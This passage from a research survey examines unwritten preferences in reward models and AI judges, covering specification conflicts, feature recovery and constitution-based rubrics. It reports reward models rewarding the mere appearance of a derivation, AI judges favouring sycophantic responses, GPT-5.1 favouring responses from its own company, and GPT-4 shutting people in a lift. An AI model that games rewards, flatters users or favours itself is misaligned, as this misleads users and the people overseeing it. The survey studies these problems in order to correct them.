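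Zhang and colleagues argue that this points to faults in the Spec. If five models respond very differently and the rules are clear and consistent, at least one response should comply. When none does, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. But a difficult request can also make all five models fail for ordinary reasons. Among scenarios with at least one flagged model, all five were flagged in 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of those with strong disagreement. Most of the increase in scenarios where all five were flagged therefore came with a general rise in violations, and the frequencies alone are modest evidence of contradictions in the Spec.

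The individual scenarios are more convincing, and they show different kinds of gap. When a request could help either a researcher or someone planning harm, refusing goes against the Spec's instruction to assume best intentions, and answering goes against its safety rules. On a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both answers broke the rule to take an objective point of view, but the Spec doesn't establish what an objective answer would be.

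A third scenario is closest to the problem of unwritten preferences. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, and the judges found all the responses compliant, though only some suggested other ways to stay safe. As with the two single haikus, the compliance check gives a reward model no basis for ranking these responses.

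The judges often disagreed about the same response. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Any two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance. For example, they disagreed about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, while Claude flagged the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. If one judge's flag had been enough, all five models would have been flagged in 49.4% of high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%.

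These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to create conflicts. Disagreement between models also can't reveal a preference they all share. If every model pads its answers, for example, comparing them won't expose the padding.

### Changing the list or the reader

The number of open pairs depends heavily on which principles are listed. In the medical example, a fourth principle against unnecessary headings would decide pair 4. A brevity principle could turn the consensus in pair 1 into a conflict if the better answer is longer. Under Buyl and colleagues' definitions, adding principles never settles a conflict, because the original two principles still conflict.

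A ranking of principles, such as the levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec, can settle a conflict between them. Buyl and colleagues count any disagreement between principles as a conflict and leave ranked principles for later work. Their figures therefore don't estimate the share of comparisons that OpenAI's or Anthropic's current documents leave undecided, which could be higher or lower.

The result also depends on the model that applies the principles. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. One response distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and the other asks whether class hierarchies are inevitable. GPT-4o judged that five principles, including human equality, favoured the first response. It also judged that the principle against giving professional advice favoured the second, though neither response gives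 such advice. Because of that one judgement, the comparison counted as a conflict between principles instead of a consensus.

With a long list, small errors like this add up. Suppose five principles correctly favour A, the other 16 are irrelevant, and each irrelevant principle has a 1% chance of wrongly favouring B. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, which is close to the share of conflicts in either dataset. Errors can also hide open pairs, since a single mistaken verdict makes indifference look like consensus.

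The answers a judge may choose from also affect the count. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 abstract values in pairs. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. With only two options, they had to pick a value, so the same uncertainty looked like a preference. Because the values were abstract, these percentages don't carry over to preference pairs. But GPT-4o also had the option of answering that neither response clearly followed a principle better, and a differently worded prompt might have changed how often it gave that answer.

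### Why more rules still need interpretation

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that no specification, however long or clear, can decide every case, so applying one will always require discretion. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, and in particular on Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that a text's meaning is settled only when a reader applies it to a situation.

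A general principle leaves open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read its terms, and how much weight it has against other principles. A developer can write another rule to settle these points, but that rule is also general and has to be applied to cases the developer didn't foresee. Razeghi concludes that adding more rules can't settle every case.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 runs an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. After hearing of a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe. Told later that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that confinement now risked more harm than good. GPT-4 had changed its reading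 of "harm" under the same law.

Razeghi shows that some judgement always remains, but not how much. Many cases are easy. For example, three haikus clearly break a rule that allows one. Razeghi relies on counts by Buyl and colleagues for how often hard cases occur, and those counts depend on the list of principles and on the reader.

Developers can also make interpretation of written principles more consistent, though some interpretation remains. He and colleagues borrowed two methods from law. One rewrites a rule when AI judges disagree about what it requires, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. The other gives the judges instructions for reading the rules, as legal canons do for courts. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both methods significantly reduced disagreement among a panel of AI judges.

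Consistency is useful in training because a reward model learns little from contradictory labels. But judges can agree on a bad reading. If they all follow an instruction to treat extra detail as a sign of helpfulness, their verdicts will become more consistent but will favour longer responses. He et al. accept that legal systems constrain ambiguity rather than remove it, and that broad rules have a legitimate advantage in circumstances nobody anticipated. Razeghi likewise wants discretion to be traceable, with a record of why one principle prevailed over another.

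He also points out that a fixed set of response pairs can't show how a policy uses its discretion. Given an unclear request, a policy might ask a question, guess, refuse or answer in part. Suppose it asks a clarifying question 30% of the time and the dataset contains no such responses. Even if the dataset otherwise matches the policy's responses, the average error measured on it could differ from the policy's real average by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

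The same limitation applies to the share of pairs that the principles leave open. During training, a reward model compares responses written by the current policy, not the ones in HH-RLHF. As the policy learns to follow the written principles, more of its responses to a prompt will comply equally well, so the principles will probably decide fewer of the remaining comparisons.

### When a choice in an open pair is a bias

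When the principles don't decide a comparison, the judge still has to choose. In pair 3 of the medical example, one careful doctor might prefer the answer that sends the user to a clinic and another might prefer the more accurate explanation, and neither would be mistaken. The share of open pairs therefore measures how much room the principles leave for unwritten preferences, but it gives little information about how judges use that room.

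The written principles leave 49% of HH-RLHF pairs open, but that figure doesn't show whether annotators favoured longer responses in those pairs. If the longer response won 60% of the open pairs and half of the others, it would win 55% of all pairs. That is about as often as it wins in the WebGPT data, from which Singhal and colleagues' reward model learned a strong preference for length. If it won only half of the open pairs, the annotators would have exercised just as much discretion without favouring length.

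Unwritten preferences can also affect pairs that the principles decide. In pair 2, the judge chose a smoother answer over an accurate one. An accidental click would produce the same label, and either label would count as arbitrary. As with the leaf example, a single pair can't show whether the judge preferred the smoother answer or misclicked.

A consistent pattern of preferences may have a good reason. In scenarios tested by Zhang and colleagues, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while Gemini models favored emotional depth and models from OpenAI and xAI favored efficiency. These differences could reflect unwritten preferences or what each company asks for. A pattern in comparisons that the written principles don't decide is evidence of bias only if it departs from some outside standard, such as the judgement of careful readers.

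## Recovering the unwritten criteria from labels and rewards

Researchers need a list of principles before they can count undecided comparisons. They can also start from the labels people gave, or the scores a reward model assigns, and look for criteria that would produce them. They can then compare those criteria with a written specification.

### Regressing rewards on a list of features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, began with a fixed list of 19 features. They took the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 Turbo mark which features each text had. Two of the features, helpfulness and harmlessness, are targets, meaning values that the training was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, are "spoiler" features, which a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted

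reward of a text = α + Σ β_f × (1 if the text has feature f, otherwise 0) + error

Each prompt has its own α, so the regression compares only responses to the same prompt. Each β estimates how many points its feature adds to the reward when the other features are equal.

They fitted the formula to two small reward models from OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets, including WebGPT, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

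| Feature | β without HH-RLHF | β with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 points corresponds to an 89% preference for a harmless text over an otherwise similar harmful one, and a gap of 0.81 points to a 69% preference for an eloquent text over a plain one. Without HH-RLHF, the preference was 30% for the harmless text and 80% for the eloquent one. Training on the dataset therefore made the reward model favor harmless text and weakened its preference for eloquence without removing it.

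After training, the reward model rewarded eloquence 39% as much as harmlessness. This ratio compares an unwritten preference with a written one, but it covers only two features in one reward model. Not every spoiler feature is an unwritten preference. The 17 such features include breaking someone's privacy, which the reward model learned to penalise, and a safety guideline would presumably endorse that penalty.

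In 26% of the pairs, the reward model trained on HH-RLHF still scored the response that people had rejected higher. Both this model and the one trained without HH-RLHF did so in 18% of the pairs. In the other 8%, only the model trained on HH-RLHF did.

Many of these labels may be noise, so the 26% is not a reliable measure of how much of the reward is unwritten. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response. Where they did favour one, they matched the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of the pairs that both ranked incorrectly. Either the labels in the second group are often mistaken, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models judge helpfulness by shared criteria that the annotators did not use. Revel and colleagues consider both explanations.

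They also had a language model change the tone of about 1,600 pairs while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred response became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong response rose by 13%. That effect is small, but it was measured by changing the text, whereas the β values are based only on correlations.

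A regression also can't give a coefficient to a feature that isn't on the list, so it would have missed ChatGPT's goblins.

### Searching for principles that reproduce the labels

A language model can propose the criteria instead. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse constitutional AI, in which written principles guide a judge model's labels. They start with labelled pairs and search for a short list of principles that lets a judge model reproduce as many of the labels as possible. The search has five steps:

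1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as picking the more polite response.
2. A clustering algorithm groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one proposal from each group at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair. Each principle votes for one of the responses or counts as not relevant.
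5. The algorithm discards principles that do not help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

The method can recover rules that the researchers know in advance. They built a dataset of 30 pairs in which the label always favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, or lemon ice cream over raspberry. The principles the method found often came close to these rules, and a judge that used those principles reproduced more labels than one without them.

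A harder test used AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons, with every label reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles, but when given principles drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on pairs the search had not used.

With the original labels, the principles made little difference because GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the labels without them. This limits how well the method can find unwritten preferences. If annotators and the judge model both favor numbered lists, the judge will reproduce the annotators' choices whether or not a principle mentions lists. High agreement between the judge and the labels therefore doesn't show that the set of principles is complete.

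Testing each principle separately avoids this problem. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out those that looked like biases, and checked how often each matched the human choice in about 13,000 pairs. The table gives the results for LMArena and PRISM, with the share of pairs to which each principle applied in parentheses.

| Principle: choose the response that… | LMArena | PRISM |
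|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |
| puts neutrality above information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

GPT-4o mini, which applied the principles, marked one response as "overly" long in 97% of the pairs, so this principle probably just picks the longer response. Its 57% is close to how often longer responses won in the WebGPT data.

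The result for vagueness is more surprising. People rejected the vaguer response nearly three times in four, yet the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers. Those models were trained on other data, but training on votes like these would not have produced that preference.

Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match the labels without any annotator having followed it. Several lists of principles may also explain the same labels equally well, just as labels alone often can't show whether annotators preferred thoroughness or length.

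### Features that nobody proposes in advance

Another approach finds the features first and names them afterwards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied it to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 preference data, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

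An embedding model first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's gives a list that represents how the two responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

To make the differences readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset. This is a small network that compresses each list of differences into a few features and then tries to rebuild the list from them. They allowed it 32 features, of which only about four could be active for a given pair. To rebuild thousands of lists under this limit, the network has to find differences that keep recurring, such as one response having emojis and the other not. A feature is positive if A has more of it, negative if B does, and zero if it is inactive. For one pair of responses, the result might be

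2.1 × (uses emojis) − 0.8 × (asks a clarifying question)

with the other 30 features at zero. In this invented case, A has more emojis and B asks a question.

For each feature, GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each pair fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values.

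The method hasn't used the labels yet, but it already shows which preferences a dataset could measure, since nobody can express a preference about something that never differs between the two responses. In PRISM, the responses differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt and was instructed to express diverse values, so the answers differ in content. For example, one might recommend luxury hotels and another budget hotels.

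The last step brings in the labels. For each feature z, the researchers fit

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × difference in word count)

and convert β into a change in the win rate. Markdown in LMArena, for example, has an effect of +19 percentage points. In an otherwise even contest, the response with more Markdown would win about 59.5% of the time and the other 40.5%.

### How much the features explain

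Movva and colleagues compared predictions from these features with those of a reward model they trained on the same labels. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a model rates A's chances higher in a random pair that A won than in a random one that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Averaged over five of the datasets, the AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward model. The researchers report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, an average of percentages that range from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF is the dataset that researchers have studied most for unwritten preferences, and most of what the reward model learned from it is not among the named features.

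*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an abstract describing the same approach on six datasets, reports that just 5–10 concepts account for much of the signal that embeddings can predict.

Some of the features correspond to reasons that annotators gave. In part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

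A feature can predict choices for a reason its name doesn't suggest. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. The annotators probably disliked the digression, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

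Averages can also hide disagreement among annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, the largest effect found there. Yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Preferences about refusals conflict across the datasets. In LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 34 points, and in HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14.

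The datasets also differ on uncertainty. HH-RLHF annotators penalised responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question by 14 points, and LMArena voters penalised cautious, noncommittal framing by 21. Reddit users favoured definitive answers by 8 points. PRISM annotators, who discussed topics such as abortion and religion, penalised definitive opinions by 8 points, but they also penalised responses that would not give any opinion on a controversial topic, by 14 points. They seem to have wanted engagement with some balance.

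Because each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several effects still changed direction between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model. The researchers warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. For example, a reward model might learn a rule that nobody would have written, favouring refusals to prompts like those in HH-RLHF and penalising refusals to prompts like those in LMArena.

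### Changing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the votes against refusals affect a reward model. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically refused a harmful or sexual request and the other complied. The researchers reversed the labels of the top 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data.

Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The "+37%" the researchers report is therefore a gain in percentage points. On the rest of the test, which includes maths and instruction following, the change in accuracy was within the margin of error.

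This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the labels and the reward model's behaviour changed with them. The corrected model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. Since every reversed label rewards a refusal, a developer would also need to check that the model doesn't now favour refusing harmless requests.

The same votes affect public rankings of language models. After the researchers reversed the labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

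### Sorting the features by what the specifications ask for

With a list of named features, one can try to compare the written and unwritten criteria directly. Movva and colleagues highlight 20 features from five datasets. The table leaves out three with effects of 3 points or less and sorts the other 17 by whether OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution endorse the annotators' preference, condemn it or don't settle it. The numbers are effects on the win rate in percentage points.

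| | What annotators favoured |
|---|---|
| Endorsed (4) | Refusing violent or illegal requests (HH-RLHF, 14); substantive answers about abortion (PRISM, 11); neutral, non-partisan language (PRISM, 9); neutrality over definitive opinions (PRISM, 8) |
| Condemned (5) | Complying instead of refusing (LMArena, 31); sexual roleplay and descriptions (LMArena, 14); direct answers over expressions of uncertainty (HH-RLHF, 14); giving personal opinions on controversial topics (PRISM, 14); definitive, unqualified answers (Reddit, 8) |
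| Unmentioned (8) | Leaving out sustainability (Community Alignment, 34); Markdown (LMArena, 19); practical steps over advice about mindset (Community Alignment, 17); optimism without critique (Community Alignment, 12); anecdotes and encouragement over guidance (Reddit, 10); popular over little-known recommendations (Community Alignment, 7); informal language (Reddit, 7); advice without clarifying questions (HH-RLHF, 7) |

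The condemned entries conflict with the companies' safety rules, with OpenAI's default of expressing uncertainty, or with its rule to take an objective point of view. Sexual content is debatable, but it counts as condemned because Movva and colleagues consider that preference potentially unsafe.

On this reading, the specifications endorse 4 of the 17 preferences, or 24%. A more generous reader could say that practical steps and direct advice are helpful, that leaving out sustainability means staying on topic, and that the HH-RLHF annotators disliked deflection rather than honest doubt. That would raise the count to 8 of 17, or 47%. The ratio of written to unwritten preferences is therefore roughly one to three or one to one, depending on the reading.

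Neither figure is an estimate of how much of a reward is unwritten. Movva and colleagues chose the 20 features because they were interesting, from 160 in their full tables, 98 of which predicted preferences. A count also gives equal weight to Markdown, which distinguished the responses in 45% of LMArena pairs, and to answers about abortion, which distinguished them in 4% of PRISM pairs. It doesn't show how much each preference would grow under best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

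The method also leaves out important preferences, both written and unwritten. The researchers controlled for length, the best documented unwritten preference, so it can't appear among the features. They also removed questions with correct answers, where a written preference for truth should matter most. These omissions push the ratio in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect. On average, a further third of what the reward model could predict has no name, so it can't be classified as written or unwritten.

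Finally, the features describe correlations in labels from people who were not applying either company's specification. Commercial preference data, which annotators label under detailed guidelines, could give a very different result.

### Testing explanations by editing responses

A reward model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its training labels. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) showed this for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. In a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "never" is more common in contradictions. The researchers had a language model edit out ten such patterns while preserving the meaning, and checked whether each classifier's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on only six. The researchers also searched the preference data in RewardBench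 2 for patterns, but didn't test whether any reward model uses them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint, applies this kind of test to reward models. A language model, the explainer, compares two responses to the same prompt and suggests what made one score higher. Another language model then adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

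One of their examples is the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. A step-by-step response that reached v = 24 scored 4.8, while a response that gave only v = 4 and "Confidence: 95%" scored 2.4. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives step-by-step solutions higher scores. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Both answers are wrong, so the model was rewarding the appearance of a derivation.

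Most explanations failed at least one of the two tests. He and colleagues compared three sources of explanations: attributes that GPT-4o picked from a fixed list, GPT-4o's own suggestions, and explainers they trained with DPO to prefer explanations that passed. The table gives the share that passed both tests for each of three reward models, using the best of the three trained explainers for each model.

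| | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a fixed list | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o's suggestions | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Trained explainer | 48.4% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

A plausible explanation of a score is therefore more likely than not to fail the test, even when it comes from a model trained to explain scores. The test is also lenient, because the score only has to move in the expected direction. If an edit shifted both scores at random, the explanation would still pass about a quarter of the time.

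An edit can also change more than one thing at once. In another example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the explainer's hypothesis is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled response raised its score by 2.7 points. But the original response claimed that cattle have wings, so the increase may have come from clearly correcting the user's mistake rather than from the order of the sentences.

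He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six features that may raise a score without improving the answer: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. A standard list of biases would omit several of these. In one illustration, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which means the same but sounds more expert.

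They then used the six features to build new training pairs. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they kept the winning response and added an unwanted feature to the losing one. To check whether the choice of features mattered, they trained a second copy of each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

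| | Original | With ordinary extra data | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of each improvement, so knowing the features contributed the other 30–40%. On JudgeBench, which measures general ability, the targeted pairs raised FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered RM-Mistral-7B's by 1.3. He and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether its responses would improve or show another unwanted feature instead.

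## Whether automated feedback enlarges the unwritten part

Most of the criteria that Revel, Findeis, Movva and their colleagues recovered came from human labels. A model can take over the labelling, then the scoring against a rubric, and finally the writing of the rubric. Each step changes where unwritten preferences can enter.

### Four stages of automation

| Stage | Unwritten preferences added | Removed | Copied |
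|---|---|---|---|
| People label pairs | Quirks of the base model and the dataset | None | Annotators' tastes |
| A model labels pairs under written principles | The judge's own leanings | Tastes of individual annotators | Human tastes that the judge absorbed in its own training |
| A model scores responses against a rubric that people wrote | Loose readings of the criteria | Many preferences for features outside the rubric | Tastes of the rubric's writers |
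| A model also writes the rubric | The model's habits about what to list | Tastes of individual rubric writers | Features of any reference answers it works from |

Public documents show that companies use automated feedback, but not what share of their feedback comes from models. Anthropic has reached at least the second stage, since Claude models use its January 2026 constitution to rank possible responses. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o and the goblins mention several reward signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

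Open developers publish more detail. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled preference pairs using nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators, without its passages on using language models. Each prompt also contained up to eight labelled examples. The developers used judges from several companies, including Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT models, so the labels didn't depend on one model's leanings. Lamparth and colleagues used a reward model from this family in their experiment with length penalties.

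### How people and models label the same pairs

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares the judgments of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with existing human labels on 27,734 pairs. The pairs came from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer. The models agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. To find where the models and people differed, the researchers used the sparse autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues and compared each feature's effect on the win rate.

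Claude and GPT-5.1 favoured responses that fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request less than people did, by about 6 percentage points. The models were closer than people to the companies' safety rules on this point, so automating feedback would weaken a human preference that contradicts those rules. Other differences have no obvious basis in a specification. All three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people favoured flexibility and openness to uncertainty.

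GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and the human chose the other, only one of the two responses fulfilled an inappropriate request. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for refusals.

When comparing pairs of answers to legal and academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. Two judges with unrelated preferences would agree on about half the pairs, so GPT-5.1 and the voters tended to prefer opposite answers. On academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal answers, while Reddit users favoured concise, informal ones. Votes are a rough standard, since users may also upvote an answer because it is funny or was posted early.

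People and models differed much less over length when they scored answers about code. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), the human and AI panels reached the same verdict in 88.2% of comparisons between systems. The AI judges gave lower scores than people at every length but were slightly less strict with long answers. Length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between AI and human scores.

*Judging the Judges* tested formatting by having two people and five AI judges compare the same 30 pairs. Four of the AI judges chose the Markdown version almost every time, more often than the people did. One of the two people was the study's first author, so this is weak evidence about readers in general. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), the differences between people and AI judges depended on the dataset. Citations influenced both similarly in some cases, but in others the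 AI judges seemed to respond to superficial features such as response length or a citation's year.

Human labels can also reflect strong preferences for length and formatting. *BA-DPO* (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd-workers and two experts judged each comparison. In 58.7% of the judgements, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer response won 73% of these. Markdown had an effect of almost the same size. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but weaker preference for length in human labels. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, but an AI judge that favours length may only be reproducing a preference that human annotators already have.

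Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's probability of preferring a response and a person's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a similar standard and model the relationship as

AI judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

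where β here is a scaling factor and γ measures the judge's additional preference for the feature. Suppose people give length a weight of 0.3, β is 1 and γ is 0.1. The AI judge then gives length a total weight of 0.4, but only 0.1 counts as bias. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that developers who want agreement with people should correct only this difference, since removing the whole 0.4 would leave the judge further from people than before. If neither people nor the judge should favour length under the written specification, all 0.4 is unwritten, and automation added a quarter of it.

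### One constitution and three AI judges

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested what happens when different models apply the same text. They turned Anthropic's constitution into a rubric and used it to estimate what three AI judges rewarded.

Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into sections and wrote criteria for each, with a quotation, a definition and a scoring scale. The researchers wanted each criterion to cover a single behaviour, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback, for example, received separate scores. Language models helped test and revise the criteria over several rounds. The final rubric had 329 criteria, about 60% of them on avoiding harm or being helpful. Many rarely applied in the experiments, so the researchers used 89 that either had scores varied enough to be informative or were needed for later adjustments.

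They then put the full constitution in the prompts of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model picked the best response from a set, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. The same model scored every response on the 89 criteria. The researchers fitted weights to each model's rankings with

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

P(response picked next) = e^reward / (sum of e^reward over the remaining responses)

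With only two responses left, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Scoring sycophancy required an extra step, because praise for a poem may be sincere. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new response, and scored how far the original response's judgement had moved from the new one towards what the user wanted to hear, ignoring changes in tone or length.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma therefore tended to rank sycophantic responses higher, even though the constitution in its prompt discourages sycophancy. All three models had the same constitution, so it can't explain why the signs differed. But each model scored its own set of candidate responses, and the fit for sycophancy used only 100 pieces of writing. Scoring errors, or other criteria that vary with sycophancy, could account for part of the difference.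 The result is good evidence that the choice of judge matters, but weaker evidence of how sycophantic each judge is.

### Correcting the weights

Because the weight was explicit, Gaebler and colleagues could change it. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and an equal penalty for shifting away from the user's opinion, so that a model couldn't earn a higher reward simply by disagreeing. For each prompt, they selected the candidate response with the highest corrected reward, then fine-tuned the model on those responses.

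To test the result, each model rated the same piece of writing twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the ratings in all three models. This was also true for written arguments, although training had included only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score.

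The researchers also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The results were similar. This rule prevents a direct reward for any listed behaviour that is undesirable under the constitution, but it can't identify an overweighted preference, because the constitution gives no figures for how much each good quality should count. Those figures still come from the judge's rankings and remain unwritten in the constitution, though developers can read and adjust them in the reward.

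Changing one weight sometimes changed other behaviour too. A higher weight on helpfulness made responses more helpful but also more harmful, because the test prompts came from cases where those two qualities conflict. It also shifted some models towards more liberal answers, though the effects on politics and harm were mostly separate. The researchers selected from fixed sets of candidate responses, so the experiment does not show whether stronger optimisation would push a policy towards something the rubric leaves out.

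### A bias that the rubric could not express

A rubric can also keep a bias in the labels out of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, varying the person's name and pronouns but keeping the rest of the description the same. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other.

The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by flipping, with probability q, each label that favoured the recommendation against the gender stereotype. As q rose from 0 to 1, the share of labels that favoured the stereotype rose from 52–58% to 100%. They trained five ordinary reward models and refitted the rubric's weights on the altered labels, then used each reward to select responses for training a policy.

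GPT-OSS policies trained with ordinary reward models recommended more stereotypical jobs as q increased. They also became more likely to recommend films that people of the named gender tend to rate highly, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. With the rubric, neither kind of recommendation changed much. Results for Gemma and Qwen were similar.

The rubric measures whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently, but not which gender benefits, so its weights can penalise or reward unequal treatment in general but can't directly reward a stereotype. The labels contained the preference, but no criterion in the rubric could easily represent it.

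The comparison probably favours the rubric somewhat. The rubric's weights also had to fit 600 unaltered rankings from the other tests, which limited how far the corrupted labels could move them, while the ordinary reward models received their extra training only on hiring pairs. A rubric also blocks only preferences that its criteria can't represent, so if annotators overvalue completeness, a rubric with a criterion for completeness will pass that preference on.

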